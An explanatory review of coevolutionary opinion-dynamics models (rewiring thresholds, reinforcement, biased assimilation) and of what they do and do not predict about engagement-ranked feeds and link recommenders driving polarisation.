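# Coevolutionary opinion models and engagement-ranked feeds: does ranking by predicted engagement predict polarisation?

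## What are coevolutionary opinion models, and why are they applied to social media feeds?

A coevolutionary opinion model is a simulation or a set of equations in which people's opinions and the links between people both change and affect each other. People influence those they are linked to, and they tend to drop contacts they disagree with and look for ones they agree with. Physicists, sociologists and computer scientists use such models to study how a population comes to agree, or splits into camps, without anyone in it aiming for either result.

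Large social media platforms use software to suggest whom to follow and decide which posts come first, and the software learns to do both from users' past behaviour. Users' behaviour therefore changes their feeds, which may in turn change the users. This feedback resembles the models closely enough that researchers often use them to argue that ranking posts by predicted engagement (clicks, likes, shares, replies and viewing time) polarises users. The resemblance is imperfect, though, and the differences matter for the argument.

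### The parts of an opinion model

The people in a model are nodes in a network, and a link means that one person can influence another. Links can run both ways, like a Facebook friendship, or one way, like following an account. Each person also holds an opinion. In their review *Opinion dynamics*, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) list the formats modellers use for opinions, which range from yes or no, through the 11-point scales of social surveys, to any number between −1 and +1. On the last scale, zero is neutral, the sign shows which side a person is on, and the distance from zero shows how strong their view is.

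An update rule is the formula for how an opinion changes after exposure to another. Starnini and colleagues describe three basic kinds. For example, a woman at +0.4 might read a post at +0.2, a milder statement from her own side.

- Under assimilation she moves towards the post. A common formula adds a fraction of the gap to her old opinion: new opinion = old opinion + μ × (post − old opinion). With μ at one half, she ends at +0.3.
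- Under distancing she moves away from the post, to +0.5, say. Modellers usually switch this rule on only where the gap is already wide.
- Under directional updating only the post's side of neutral decides which way she moves. A positive post makes her more positive, so she again moves up.

If she reads a post at exactly +0.4, her own position, assimilation and distancing leave her where she is, but directional updating still makes her more extreme. So whether like-minded posts make people more extreme depends heavily on which rule the modeller chose, even before a recommender is added. Many models also include a similarity bias. In bounded-confidence models, for example, two people influence each other only if their opinions differ by less than a set threshold.

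A rewiring rule makes an opinion model coevolutionary. Rewiring means dropping one link and forming another, as when someone unfollows one account and follows a different one. The rule usually builds in homophily, the tendency to link to, or interact with, similar people. The result is an adaptive network, one whose links change in response to the states of its nodes. The modeller must also choose how often people rewire compared with how often they change their minds. In a much-copied 2006 model by Holme and Newman, the outcome depends on this ratio.

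### How an engagement-ranked feed works

An engagement-ranked feed orders posts by how likely the user is to engage with each one. Companies describe the process in broadly similar terms, and the most detailed account is the code and documentation that X (2026) has published for its "For You" feed. The process has six steps.

1. Gather candidate posts. X draws on recent posts from accounts the user follows and on posts from the rest of the platform that a model picks out using the user's past engagement. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. On Facebook, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a lightweight model then cuts the pool to about 500 posts.
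2. Predict each form of engagement. X's model estimates the probability of 15 separate actions for every post. They include liking, replying, reposting, lingering and following the author, but also blocking, muting and reporting.
3. Combine the predictions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results: score = Σ (weight × probability). Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights.
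4. Show the posts with the highest scores, after some adjustments. X, for instance, marks down repeated posts by one author so that nobody fills the screen.
5. Log the response, which includes scrolling past as well as clicking.
6. Retrain the model on the new records. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI coevolution*, describe the result as a potentially endless cycle in which choices train the recommender and the recommender influences the next choices. They add that researchers have no information on how often platforms retrain.

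The ranking depends on the weights as much as on the predictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. A friend's holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.19. A political jibe has a 5% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report, so it scores 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.25 and ranks first. If the weight on replies is cut from 10 to 3, the photo ranks first, by 0.12 to 0.04, although the user and the predictions are the same.

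Outsiders rarely know the real weights. When X released its new code in January 2026, Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that the weights and training data appeared to be missing. An earlier release, when the platform was still called Twitter, did include weights, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* warned that platforms change them frequently.

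Accounts differ on how fully engagement describes the way platforms rank posts. Cunningham argues in *Ranking by Engagement* that platforms rank posts mainly by how likely users are to engage with them, because in experiments users with engagement-ranked feeds keep coming back more than users with unranked ones. In a reply published by Lawfare, people with long experience of working in and studying platforms wrote that focusing only on engagement misses much of how companies rank. Meta also asks people in surveys whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict what else they will find worthwhile. "Engagement-ranked" therefore describes the main factor in ranking, but not the only one. The usual comparison is the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and which Facebook and X still offer as an option.

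### Recommending links and ranking content

Platforms run two kinds of recommender, which discussions of polarisation often conflate. Link recommendation suggests whom to follow or befriend. Content ranking determines which posts a person sees and in what order.

Facebook's friend suggestions are an example of link recommendation. Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* explains that the software gathers candidates, such as friends of friends and members of shared groups, and scores them on, among other things, how likely the user is to send a request and how likely the other person is to accept it. Once a link forms, it adds the new friend's posts to the pool of posts the feed can show every day until somebody breaks it. A ranked post, by contrast, is a single exposure, and the next refresh may bring something quite different.

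In a model, link recommendation changes the network, whereas content ranking can leave the network unchanged and alter whose posts users see, so a result about one may not apply to the other. Both matter in practice. According to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), 49.6% of US Facebook Feed views in the second quarter of 2026 came through existing links, meaning friends, joined groups and followed accounts. Another 36.6% came from recommended posts by sources the viewer had no connection to, and the remainder from minor products and logging discrepancies.

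The two kinds of recommender also affect each other. A content ranker can change the network by showing users posts that lead them to follow new accounts. X predicts 15 actions, including whether the user will follow the post's author, and Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists the chance of joining a group as one of its predictions.

### Two loops and a hypothesis

Set next to each other, the loop in the models and the loop on the platform look like this:

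| | Coevolutionary opinion model | Engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A person meets the opinions of linked people | A person sees the posts with the highest scores |
| Response | The opinion moves by the update rule | The person clicks, replies, follows, blocks or scrolls past, and may change their mind |
| Adjustment | The person rewires, usually towards similar people | The platform retrains the ranker on the logged response |
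| Next round | More similar neighbours | More posts like those that drew a response |

The feedback loop in the models depends on users' opinions, whereas the platform's loop depends on engagement and can operate without any measure of opinion. A scoring formula like X's gives an angry reply to an opponent the same weight as a friendly reply to an ally. Applying the models to a platform therefore requires an assumption about how engagement relates to opinion. Many models avoid this by replacing the trained ranker with a similarity rule, a fixed formula that favours similar opinions or shared contacts.

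With that assumption in place, the hypothesis that engagement ranking polarises people is a chain:

1. The ranker learns which posts a user reacts to and shows more of them, whether agreeable or provocative.
2. The user's opinions shift, and so do the user's links.
3. The new behaviour trains the ranker, which leans further in the same direction.
4. Over many rounds, groups of users move apart.

Promoting agreeable content and promoting provocative content are different mechanisms. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) describe the first in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. By steadily promoting content that matches users' preferences, recommenders can narrow what people see, foster echo chambers and polarise opinion. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, describes the second in a comment the institute published on X's code. Wiedemann says the model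 learned from likes, replies and reposts that anger keeps people on the platform, and that populist and right-wing accounts gain from this because insults and emotional content draw quick reactions, including outrage.

The two stories depend on different psychological assumptions. A feed of agreeable posts makes people more extreme if something like directional updating is at work. Under plain assimilation, it mostly makes allies more alike, and the camps stay apart because they seldom meet. A feed of provocations may show people the other side at its worst, but it drives them apart only if they recoil from what they read. In either story, the feedback loop can break at any step. People may click on a post without changing their opinions, or change their opinions and still follow the same accounts. Pedreschi and colleagues found only a handful of studies that analyse the whole loop rather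 than the influence of recommendations at one moment.

### Four meanings of polarisation

The last step of the chain, "groups move apart", is the vaguest. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) counts at least twelve definitions of polarisation in the literature. The debate about feeds is mostly about four outcomes.

Variance measures how widely opinions spread around their average. For N people with opinions xᵢ and mean opinion x̄, it is (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)². It is zero when everyone agrees and, on a bounded scale, largest when half the population is at each end. Many authors report its square root, the standard deviation.

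Mean distance from neutral is (1/N) Σ |xᵢ| on a scale where zero is neutral. It measures how extreme people's opinions are, whichever side they are on. If everyone holds the opinion +1 on a scale from −1 to +1, the mean distance is as high as possible but the variance is zero, which is why Starnini and colleagues treat extremeness as separate from polarisation.

Fragmentation concerns the network. It occurs when the network splits into groups with few or no links between them, and the simplest measure is the number of connected components, sets of people among whom some path of links runs from anyone to anyone else. (The word is slippery. Starnini and colleagues also use it for clusters of opinion, which can form without a single link breaking.)

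Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, compute all three for the same simulated population, because very different networks can have the same spread of opinions. In a network of ten people, for example, five might hold the opinion −0.6 and five +0.6. Each group forms a ring with five links, and two more links join the rings, so there are twelve links and one connected component. The mean opinion is 0, the variance is 0.36 and the mean distance from neutral is 0.6. Then one person in each ring drops a different one of the two joining links and links to somebody in their own ring instead. There are still twelve links, and all the opinion measures are unchanged because nobody has changed their mind. But the network now has two components, and no message can pass between them. A researcher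 who tracked only opinions would miss this split. The component count can also miss a loss of contact between the groups, since it would have stayed at one if a single link between the rings had survived.

The outcomes can also occur at different times. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) describes simulated societies in which the network can separate before opinions diverge.

Affective polarisation, the fourth outcome, is a person's warmth towards their own political side minus their warmth towards the other. Warmth is usually rated on 100-point scales, so a voter who gives their own party 80 and the opposing party 30 scores 50. Affective polarisation is based on group identity rather than opinions, so a person with moderate views on every issue can still score high.

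Models mostly measure the first three. A simulation records every node's exact opinion and every link, but its nodes usually have no party to like or dislike, and Starnini and colleagues leave affective polarisation out of their survey of polarisation models. Field experiments mostly measure the fourth, affective polarisation, which takes only a couple of survey questions. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), for example, cites an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues that reranked posts expressing partisan animosity and tested whether affective polarisation changed. Participants' networks may still have split even if such an experiment finds no change in warmth towards the other side. A model that correctly predicts a split also doesn't show that anyone has come to dislike the other side more.

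## What happens when opinions and links change together?

If people copy their contacts' opinions and also replace contacts they disagree with, the population ends up either largely in agreement or split into like-minded groups. The outcome depends mostly on how often people change contacts compared with how often they change their minds. Whether anyone's opinion becomes more extreme depends instead on the model's rule for updating opinions.

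### Copying and rewiring

In *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions* (2006), Holme and Newman combine both processes in what they describe as perhaps the simplest model to do so. Its opinions are labels, like religions, so no two are closer than any other two and none is more extreme than another. The simulation starts with random links and opinions, then repeats the following step.

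1. Pick a person at random. If they have no links, do nothing.
2. With probability φ, pick one of that person's links and move its far end to a random person who shares their opinion.
3. Otherwise, pick one of the person's neighbours at random and copy that neighbour's opinion.

Both moves tend to reduce the number of links between people who disagree. Eventually none are left, and every connected component holds a single opinion. Holme and Newman call this end state "consensus" even when it consists of hundreds of groups with no contact between them, so group size is the relevant measure.

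At φ = 1 nobody changes their mind, so each group consists of people who started with the same opinion. With ten people per opinion, the groups have about ten members. At φ = 0 nobody changes contacts, and one opinion eventually takes over each component of the original network. If people have four links on average, a single component contains nearly everyone.

Between these extremes there is a threshold. In Holme and Newman's simulations, it is at φ = 0.458 ± 0.008 for an average of four links per person and ten people per opinion. Below the threshold, a sizeable share of the population ends up with one opinion and the rest split into small groups. Above it, there are only small groups, and even the largest group's share of the population shrinks towards zero as the population grows. The threshold moves if people have more links or if more people share each opinion at the start, but a small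 change in the balance between rewiring and copying can still change the structure of a whole society.

Large populations can also split much faster than they reach agreement. With rewiring alone, the number of updates per person needed for a split grows with the logarithm of the population. With copying alone, the number needed for agreement grows in proportion to the population. Going from a thousand people to a million therefore doubles the updates per person needed for a split, but multiplies those needed for agreement by a thousand.

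### Where the threshold comes from

In an example network of six people, A, B and C share one opinion and form a triangle, while D, E and F hold the opposite opinion and form another. A link between C and D joins the two triangles, and it is the only link across which anyone can change their mind. Suppose C acts on it (if D acts, the result is the mirror image).

- With probability φ, C moves the link to A or B. (Holme and Newman allow a second link between the same two people.) The triangles are now separate for good, because everyone left in each of them agrees and new links only go to people who agree.
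- With probability 1 − φ, C copies D. C and D now agree, but C disagrees with A and B. One disagreeing link has become two.

More generally, if the person who copies has k links, one disagreeing link disappears and k − 1 new ones take its place. The expected number of disagreeing links after the event is therefore (1 − φ)(k − 1). If this is greater than 1, disagreeing links multiply, and they hold the network together. If it is less than 1, they die out and the network splits. Setting it equal to 1 gives the threshold:

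φc = (k − 2)/(k − 1)

In *Generic absorbing transition in coevolution dynamics*, Vazquez, Eguíluz and San Miguel (2007) derived the same formula by a more general method for the adaptive voter model, in which each person holds one of two opinions. With four links per person (k = 4), the formula gives 2/3, but the population in their simulations split at about 0.38.

The formula overestimates the threshold because it treats disagreeing links as independent. In the example, both of C's new disagreements vanish if C goes back to the old opinion, so disagreement spreads less easily than the formula implies. Böhme and Gross (2010), in *Analytical calculation of fragmentation transitions in adaptive networks*, tracked such groups of links together, which lowers the threshold from 1/2 to 1/3 for three links per person. A refined version, which lets some people have more links than others, agrees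 closely with simulations.

That still leaves a gap between 0.38 and Holme and Newman's 0.458, but the two models also have different rules. Vazquez and colleagues start with two halves of a population and look for the point at which they separate, whereas Holme and Newman start with many small camps and look for the point at which one of them can grow large. Holme and Newman also let people move any link, including one to somebody who already agrees with them, so some rewiring only reshuffles contacts within a camp. In the two-opinion model, nothing changes unless the chosen pair disagree. The same value of φ therefore describes somewhat different behaviour in the two models, and neither number measures when a real network would split.

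Where the new link goes also matters. Basak, Durrett and Zhang (2015), in *The Evolving Voter Model on Thick Graphs*, compare two versions of the two-opinion model. If people rewire only to those who agree with them, the threshold is about 0.42 in a random network with four links per person. Above it the minority keeps roughly its original share, and below it the minority almost disappears. If people instead rewire to anyone at random, the threshold depends on the minority's initial size. Below it a minority survives, and its final size no longer depends on its initial size. Basu and Sly (2015), in *Evolving Voter Model on Dense Random Graphs*, proved that both versions have a threshold when the network is dense, so the evidence for the effect does not rest on simulation alone.

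Most of these models use two-way links, but one-way links, such as social media follows, can make a network more fragile. In *Early fragmentation in the adaptive voter model on directed networks*, Zschaler, Böhme and colleagues (2011) found that a one-way network can split far below the estimated threshold if many people have few outgoing links.

The relative speed of changes in opinions and social connections also matters in a model without links. In *Co-evolving networks for opinion and social dynamics in agent-based models*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Vu and Nagel (2024) place people in an abstract "social space", where they drift towards others on their side of an issue and away from opponents. The whole population comes to agree if people move slowly compared with how fast they change their minds, but if they move quickly, they separate into clusters and then reach agreement within each one.

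### Opinions on a scale

To study extremeness, modellers need opinions that are numbers, because a label cannot be moderate or extreme. Models that add rewiring to numerical opinions most often use bounded confidence, in which people influence each other only if their opinions are close enough. For example, if opinions run from 0 to 1 and the threshold, or tolerance, is 0.3, linked people at 0.2 and 0.4 might both move to 0.3, while people at 0.2 and 0.6 ignore each other.

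In Kozma and Barrat's model (*Consensus formation on adaptive networks*, 2007), people can drop a neighbour whose opinion is outside their tolerance and link to a random person instead. On a fixed network with ten links per person, nearly everyone ends up agreeing if the tolerance is above about 0.256. Rewiring raises this threshold, and more frequent rewiring raises it further, because people can drop a neighbour before their neighbours' neighbours have had time to bring the two sides together.

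At low tolerance, though, rewiring has the opposite effect and leaves far fewer groups. On a fixed network, many people have no neighbour whose opinion is close enough for them to talk, so they stay alone or in tiny groups. When they can rewire, they keep changing links until they find someone they can talk to. Rewiring can therefore both break up large groups and bring isolated people together. The groups that remain after rewiring have no links between them, whereas a fixed network stays connected whatever its members think.

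Kozma and Barrat also tried a rule under which people outside each other's tolerance still compromise occasionally. Under this rule, people on a fixed network always agree eventually, however narrow the tolerance. The population can end up split only if people can also rewire their links.

Kan, Feng and Porter (2021), in *An Adaptive Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics on Networks*, added homophily to the search for new contacts. They also set separate limits on how far apart two people's opinions can be before they stop influencing each other and before one of them cuts the link. In simulations of 1,000 people, agreement required an influence limit of about 0.26 without rewiring and up to about 0.34 when people cut links readily.

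Two of their results show that the final state can be misleading. In one run, everybody finished near the middle of the scale, but in two subgroups whose opinions differed by about 0.0003, and the network still appeared to have separate communities. Any opinion measure would record this as agreement. In other runs, where people were open to influence but quick to cut links, a few isolated individuals remained at the ends of the scale. Most of them had been extreme from the start, and the rest of the population had quickly become more moderate and then cut links with them, although the final state alone could suggest that isolation had radicalised them.

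In these models, opinions can't move outside the range they started in. Copying an opinion creates no new one, and a compromise always lies between two existing opinions. Rewiring changes who meets whom without changing anyone's opinion, so it doesn't widen the range. A moderate can still become more extreme within that range by moving towards an extreme neighbour's opinion.

When both people in a pair move to the midpoint, as in Kozma and Barrat's main model, the variance cannot rise either. Opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a variance of about 0.083. If the population then gathers in two equal camps at 0.25 and 0.75, the variance falls to about 0.063. Many physicists would still call the result polarised. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto, 2007), for example, uses "polarization" for the survival of exactly two opinions out of many, however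 far apart they are. In this literature, "rewiring causes polarisation" may therefore mean only that rewiring produces two camps.

Averaging can increase the variance of opinions if people also hold a fixed opinion they can return to. In *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization*, Bhalla, Lechowicz and Musco (2023) give each person a fixed innate opinion and an expressed one, which is the average of the innate opinion and the neighbours' expressed opinions. Contact with opponents holds expressed opinions near the middle, and as those links disappear, expressed opinions drift back towards innate ones. The variance can rise, but never above that of the innate opinions. In the simulations, dropping neighbours who disagreed left polarisation low unless the model also suggested friends of friends as new contacts.

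### Reinforcement: the model by Baumann and colleagues

To get from moderate opinions to extreme ones, a model needs an update rule that can carry people past their contacts. The best-known example with changing contacts comes from Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*. Opinions can be any positive or negative number, with zero as neutral, and person i's opinion changes at the rate

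dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + K Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(t) tanh(α xⱼ)

The first term pulls the opinion back towards neutral, so a person without contacts gradually loses interest. The second adds up the influence of others. Aᵢⱼ(t) is 1 when person j influences person i at time t and 0 otherwise, and K is the strength of social influence. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1, so each contact pushes i towards the contact's own side of the issue, and even an extremist's push is limited.

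The parameter α represents how controversial the issue is. People with moderate opinions have hardly any influence on others when α is low, but nearly full influence when it is high. The model uses a form of directional updating, which modellers often call reinforcement because two people on the same side push each other towards more extreme opinions.

Suppose two people are in permanent contact, both have the opinion 0.5, and K = 3. If α = 3, each receives a push of 3 × tanh(1.5), or about 2.7, against a pull towards neutral of 0.5. Both opinions rise, and they settle only when push and pull balance, near 3. If α = 0.05, the push is only about 0.07, so both opinions fade to zero. For this pair the tipping point is where K × α = 1. For a whole population without homophily, Baumann and colleagues derive a similar threshold:

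αc ≈ 1/[(1 + r)Km⟨a⟩]

Here m⟨a⟩ is the average number of contacts a person starts in each time step, and r is the chance that the person who starts a contact is also influenced by it. The more people interact, the less controversial an issue has to be for opinions to move away from neutral.

The model includes homophily by making the probability that person i contacts person j proportional to |xᵢ − xⱼ|^(−β). At β = 0 people choose contacts at random, while at β = 3 they are eight times as likely to choose someone whose opinion is half as far from their own. Baumann and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with opinions spaced evenly between −1 and +1, and found three outcomes with K = 3.

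| Controversy (α) | Homophily (β) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | Everyone becomes neutral |
| 3 | 0 | Everyone moves to the same side and becomes more extreme |
| 3 | 3 | Two camps form on opposite sides and become more extreme |

In this model, controversy and social influence mostly determine whether people become extreme, and homophily determines whether they go in one direction or two. On an uncontroversial issue, everyone ends up neutral even when homophily is fairly strong. With moderate homophily, one of the two camps eventually absorbs the other, although the time this takes grows at least exponentially with β.

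Baumann and colleagues note that β may include the effects of social media algorithms as well as people's own preferences. Their model can therefore be applied to feeds by treating a platform that shows people similar users as a higher β. But the model draws a new set of contacts at every step, because it assumes that online interactions change much faster than opinions. It has no equivalent of a follow that outlasts the feed that prompted it, and nothing in it learns from clicks.

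Baumann and colleagues tested the model against Twitter debates on gun control, Obamacare and abortion. In both the simulations and the data, opinions form two peaks, more active users tend to be more extreme, and people's neighbours mostly think as they do. The model can therefore realistically reproduce a divided debate. The match is weaker evidence about how the division arose, because the test compares patterns at one time and doesn't track changes in individual users. People who were already extreme might instead have tweeted more and followed each other.

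### Why homophily needed biased assimilation

Opinions can also move past their original extremes without reinforcement. In *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) tested the common claim that mixing mainly with like-minded people is enough to polarise a society. They used the standard averaging model, in which everyone repeatedly moves to a weighted average of their own opinion and their neighbours'. The network in their model is fixed but can have any degree of homophily, so it covers any pattern of links that rewiring might have produced.

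One measure of disagreement in a network is the sum, over all links, of the squared difference in opinion multiplied by the link's strength. Averaging opinions provably never increases this total on any connected network, so homophily may slow agreement but can't make neighbours disagree more overall.

The proof depends partly on the measure, as the paper acknowledges. Two hostile camps with few links between them have a low total, because the measure counts only linked pairs of people. If one counts every pair, the standard averaging model can increase disagreement, but a related process in which people move towards the average of whatever group they are in cannot. Under either process, everyone's opinion stays within the original range of opinions.

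Dandekar and colleagues therefore added biased assimilation, the tendency to accept evidence that supports one's opinion and pick holes in evidence against it. They took the idea from a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which people with opposing views became more extreme after seeing the same inconclusive evidence. In the model, a person with opinion x between 0 and 1 hears neighbours whose average opinion is s. If she gives her own opinion and theirs equal weight, the rule is

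new x = (x + xᵇs) / [1 + xᵇs + (1 − x)ᵇ(1 − s)]

where b is the strength of the bias. Suppose she is at 0.7 and her neighbours average 0.5, so that what she hears is perfectly balanced. With b = 0 the rule is plain averaging, and she moves to 0.6. With b = 1 she stays at 0.7. With b = 2 she moves to about 0.73, and if she keeps hearing the same balanced mixture she will approach 1.

They then applied the rule to two groups of equal size whose opinions start on opposite sides of 0.5. Homophily, h, is the density of links within groups divided by the density of links between them.

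- If b is at least 1, the groups move to 0 and 1.
- If b is below 1 but at least 2/(h + 1), the groups settle at different opinions short of the extremes.
- If b is below 2/(h + 1), everyone ends up at one half.

When homophily h is 4, for instance, lasting disagreement requires a bias of at least 0.4, but when h is 9 it requires only 0.2. More homophily therefore lets disagreement last at a lower bias, but it does not change the bias needed to drive the groups to the extremes, which is 1 for any h above 1.

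### The same rewiring under different update rules

Distancing, which modellers often call repulsion, gives homophily another role. For example, the woman at +0.4 on a scale from −1 to +1 might have two contacts, one at +0.6 and one at −0.6. She unfollows the one at −0.6 and follows a second person at +0.6.

- Under averaging, if she moves halfway to her contacts' mean, she would have gone to +0.2 before the switch and goes to +0.5 after it. With repetition she approaches +0.6 but cannot pass it.
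- Under reinforcement, the two contacts' pushes used to cancel out. Now both push her upwards, and they can carry her past +0.6.
- Under repulsion, the opponent was pushing her up the scale. Unfollowing him removes that push.

So the same change of contacts makes her more extreme under averaging and reinforcement but can keep her from becoming more extreme under repulsion. Baumann and colleagues cite earlier models in which repulsion and homophily together reduced polarisation, because people who avoided their opponents were not pushed further away by them. In such models, a feed that favours similar opinions would reduce polarisation, and one that mixes the two sides would increase it.

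A threshold for network splitting appears whether opinions are labels or numbers, and also in a social space without links. This gives fairly good support to Castellano and colleagues, who argue that large-scale behaviour does not depend on small details, as physicists often do when defending simple models. Even so, the copying rule matters. Min and San Miguel (2017), in *Fragmentation transitions in a coevolving nonlinear voter model*, made copying nonlinear and found a further outcome, in which both opinions coexist in one connected network for a time that grows exponentially with the population. They also found abrupt transitions that the ordinary voter model lacks. The argument fails for extremeness, because averaging rules it out and reinforcement can produce it from the same starting opinions.

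Choosing the right rule is hard. Castellano and colleagues complained in 2007 that modellers had justified most of their rules by vague plausibility, with little connection to anything measurable. There is more data now, but different rules can fit the same observation. Starnini and colleagues point out that repulsion and reinforcement can both explain why someone becomes more extreme after reading a milder version of her own view. Yet they have opposite implications for what she should see next, so a model's prediction that a feed will polarise people depends as much on how they respond to what they read as on whom they follow.

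## What do the models predict when the recommender is a fixed similarity rule?

Most models with a similarity rule predict that recommendations divide people, but the kind of division varies. The network may split into two blocs or many small groups, and opinions may become more or less extreme. The result depends on whether the rule favours similar opinions or shared contacts, whether it changes people's links or only what they see, and how people update their opinions.

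### The recommender as a formula

In the model by Dantas Franco and colleagues, each person in turn receives one suggested contact, always accepts it, and drops an existing contact at random. The suggestion is a weighted random draw from everyone the person has no link to. If the recommender uses shared contacts, the chance of drawing a particular candidate is proportional to

(number of shared contacts)^η

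If it uses opinions, the chance is proportional to

(distance between the two opinions)^(−β)

The exponents η and β set how strongly similarity raises a person's chance of being chosen, and a small noise term gives everyone some chance. Suppose three candidates share six, three and one contacts with the user. Without the noise, all three have the same chance at η = 0. At η = 1 their chances are 60%, 30% and 10%, and at η = 3 they are 89%, 11% and less than 1%. Setting β to 0, 1 and 3 gives the same three sets of chances for candidates whose opinions are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 away from the user's.

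A weight ρ between 0 and 1 then mixes the two:

chance = ρ × (chance based on opinions) + (1 − ρ) × (chance based on shared contacts)

Similar formulas can govern who talks to whom or which posts people see. In an early example, *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019) changed a bounded-confidence model so that people with similar opinions were more likely to meet. The population split into separate opinion groups more readily.

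### Recommending contacts

A recommender can divide opinions without using any information about them. *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (Santos, Lelkes and Levin, 2021) simulates one that favours linking people with many shared contacts. Opinions in its model change by reinforcement, as in the model by Baumann and colleagues. The recommended links create tight communities whose members mostly influence each other, so a slight lean to one side can grow into a strong one while another community moves the opposite way. In populations where some people move towards outsiders' opinions and others move away from them, linking people with few shared contacts led to more moderate opinions.

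In the model by Bhalla and colleagues, by contrast, polarisation stays low when friend-of-a-friend suggestions act alone. The update rule probably explains the difference. People's fixed innate opinions are initially unrelated to the network, so a tight community contains people from both sides, and averaging keeps their expressed opinions near neutral. If opinions were updated by reinforcement instead, the same community could drift to one extreme.

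Polarisation also depends on how many contacts people have. In Bhalla and colleagues' simulations of 1,000 people, it starts to weaken at around 32 contacts per person. Each person then has about 1,000 friends of friends (32 × 32), so the suggestions are almost random. With 100 contacts each, polarisation hardly rises even when people drop contacts who disagree with them.

Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, tested what happens when people can find new contacts only among friends of friends. They simulated 100 people, split evenly between two opinions, and ran every setting 500 times. At each step, a random person either copies a neighbour's opinion or moves a link to someone who agrees with them, much as in Holme and Newman's model. Under global rewiring, the new contact can be anyone who agrees. Under local rewiring, which represents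 "people you may know" suggestions, the new contact must also be a friend of a friend, and if none agrees, the person keeps the old link.

Frequent global rewiring splits the population into two blocs of nearly equal size. Local rewiring instead breaks it into many small groups and leaves some people with no contacts. This fragmentation is greatest in networks that start out clustered, meaning that a person's contacts often know each other. The most common group size there is about 8, compared with 18 or more in the other networks tested. Groups stay small because the search range is short, so a group that has lost its outside links can't find the rest of its camp. The sharp threshold also disappears, and the largest group shrinks gradually as rewiring becomes more frequent.

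Local rewiring also leaves the two opinions closer to an even split. Veider and colleagues write the opposite in their conclusion, but their results show the imbalance falling. They count a more even split as more polarisation, although nobody in a model with only two opinions can become more extreme.

Dantas Franco and colleagues found a similar contrast with opinions on a scale. They first made both kinds of similarity equally strong and varied the weight between them. When the formula depended mainly on opinions, the population split into two groups of about the same size on opposite sides. When it depended mainly on shared contacts, one large group formed on one side and many small groups opposed it.

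Populations were most moderate when the recommender combined a strong preference for similar opinions (high β) with a weak preference for shared contacts (η below 1). With between half and three quarters of the weight on opinions, two camps of similar size formed but kept links to each other. With more weight on opinions, the links between the camps thinned and both became more extreme. With less than half the weight on opinions, everyone moved to the same side.

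### Recommending posts

*Segregation Before Polarization* compares how recommended posts affect people's opinions and whom they follow, in simulations of 500 people who each follow about 15 others. Opinions run from −1 to +1, and people move towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of their own opinion. They may also unfollow someone whose post is outside that range and follow the author of a recommended post they find agreeable.

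The study compares a recommender that shows the posts closest to the user's opinion with one that shows recent posts by people who share the most contacts with the user. The second represents link recommendation, although it also works by showing posts.

The study uses an index to show whether the network or the opinions separate first. The index tracks how far links have become concentrated among similar people while opinions diverge, and it is near 1 if the network separates first and near 0 if opinions do. When people change their minds and their contacts at comparable rates, showing them the opinions closest to their own makes the network more likely to separate first. A post at 0.41 barely changes the opinion of a reader at 0.40, but it gives that reader a like-minded author to follow.

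In runs where the network separated first, the opinion-based recommender also produced 54% more closed triangles, in which a person follows two people and one of those two follows the other. In the study, these triangles count as the smallest unit of an echo chamber. But in populations that eventually agreed, showing people the opinions closest to their own often avoided a temporary phase of high polarisation. In some settings where people changed their minds much faster than their contacts, the recommender made opinions more likely to separate first. The same rule can therefore have opposite effects depending on how readily people are persuaded.

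*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) compared links and posts more directly. Language models played 100 users, who had an average of five contacts each and wrote and read posts about remote work. After reading a post, the model chose the user's new opinion from 11 levels, which the simulation converted to numbers between −1 and +1.

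One recommender added 200 links to the network before the run. The other left the network unchanged and showed each post to four extra people. The two should give roughly the same exposure, since 200 new links among 100 people add four contacts per person. Each recommender chose its links or recipients either by shared contacts or by a score that combined closeness in the network with similarity of opinion.

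Without recommendations, the final variance of opinions averaged 0.64 over ten runs. All four combinations raised it, by 0.05 (links chosen by shared contacts) to 0.12 (posts chosen by the combined score). The mean distance from neutral rose from 0.80 to between 0.90 and 0.92. Recommending links and recommending posts had similar effects.

Part of the increase came from people reading more. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues stopped each run after the same number of exposures as the baseline, the increases in variance shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. The experiment had no condition with random recommendations, so we can't tell how much of the remaining increase is due to similarity. Very large numbers of recommendations sometimes led to less polarisation than moderate numbers, perhaps because they brought opponents into contact.

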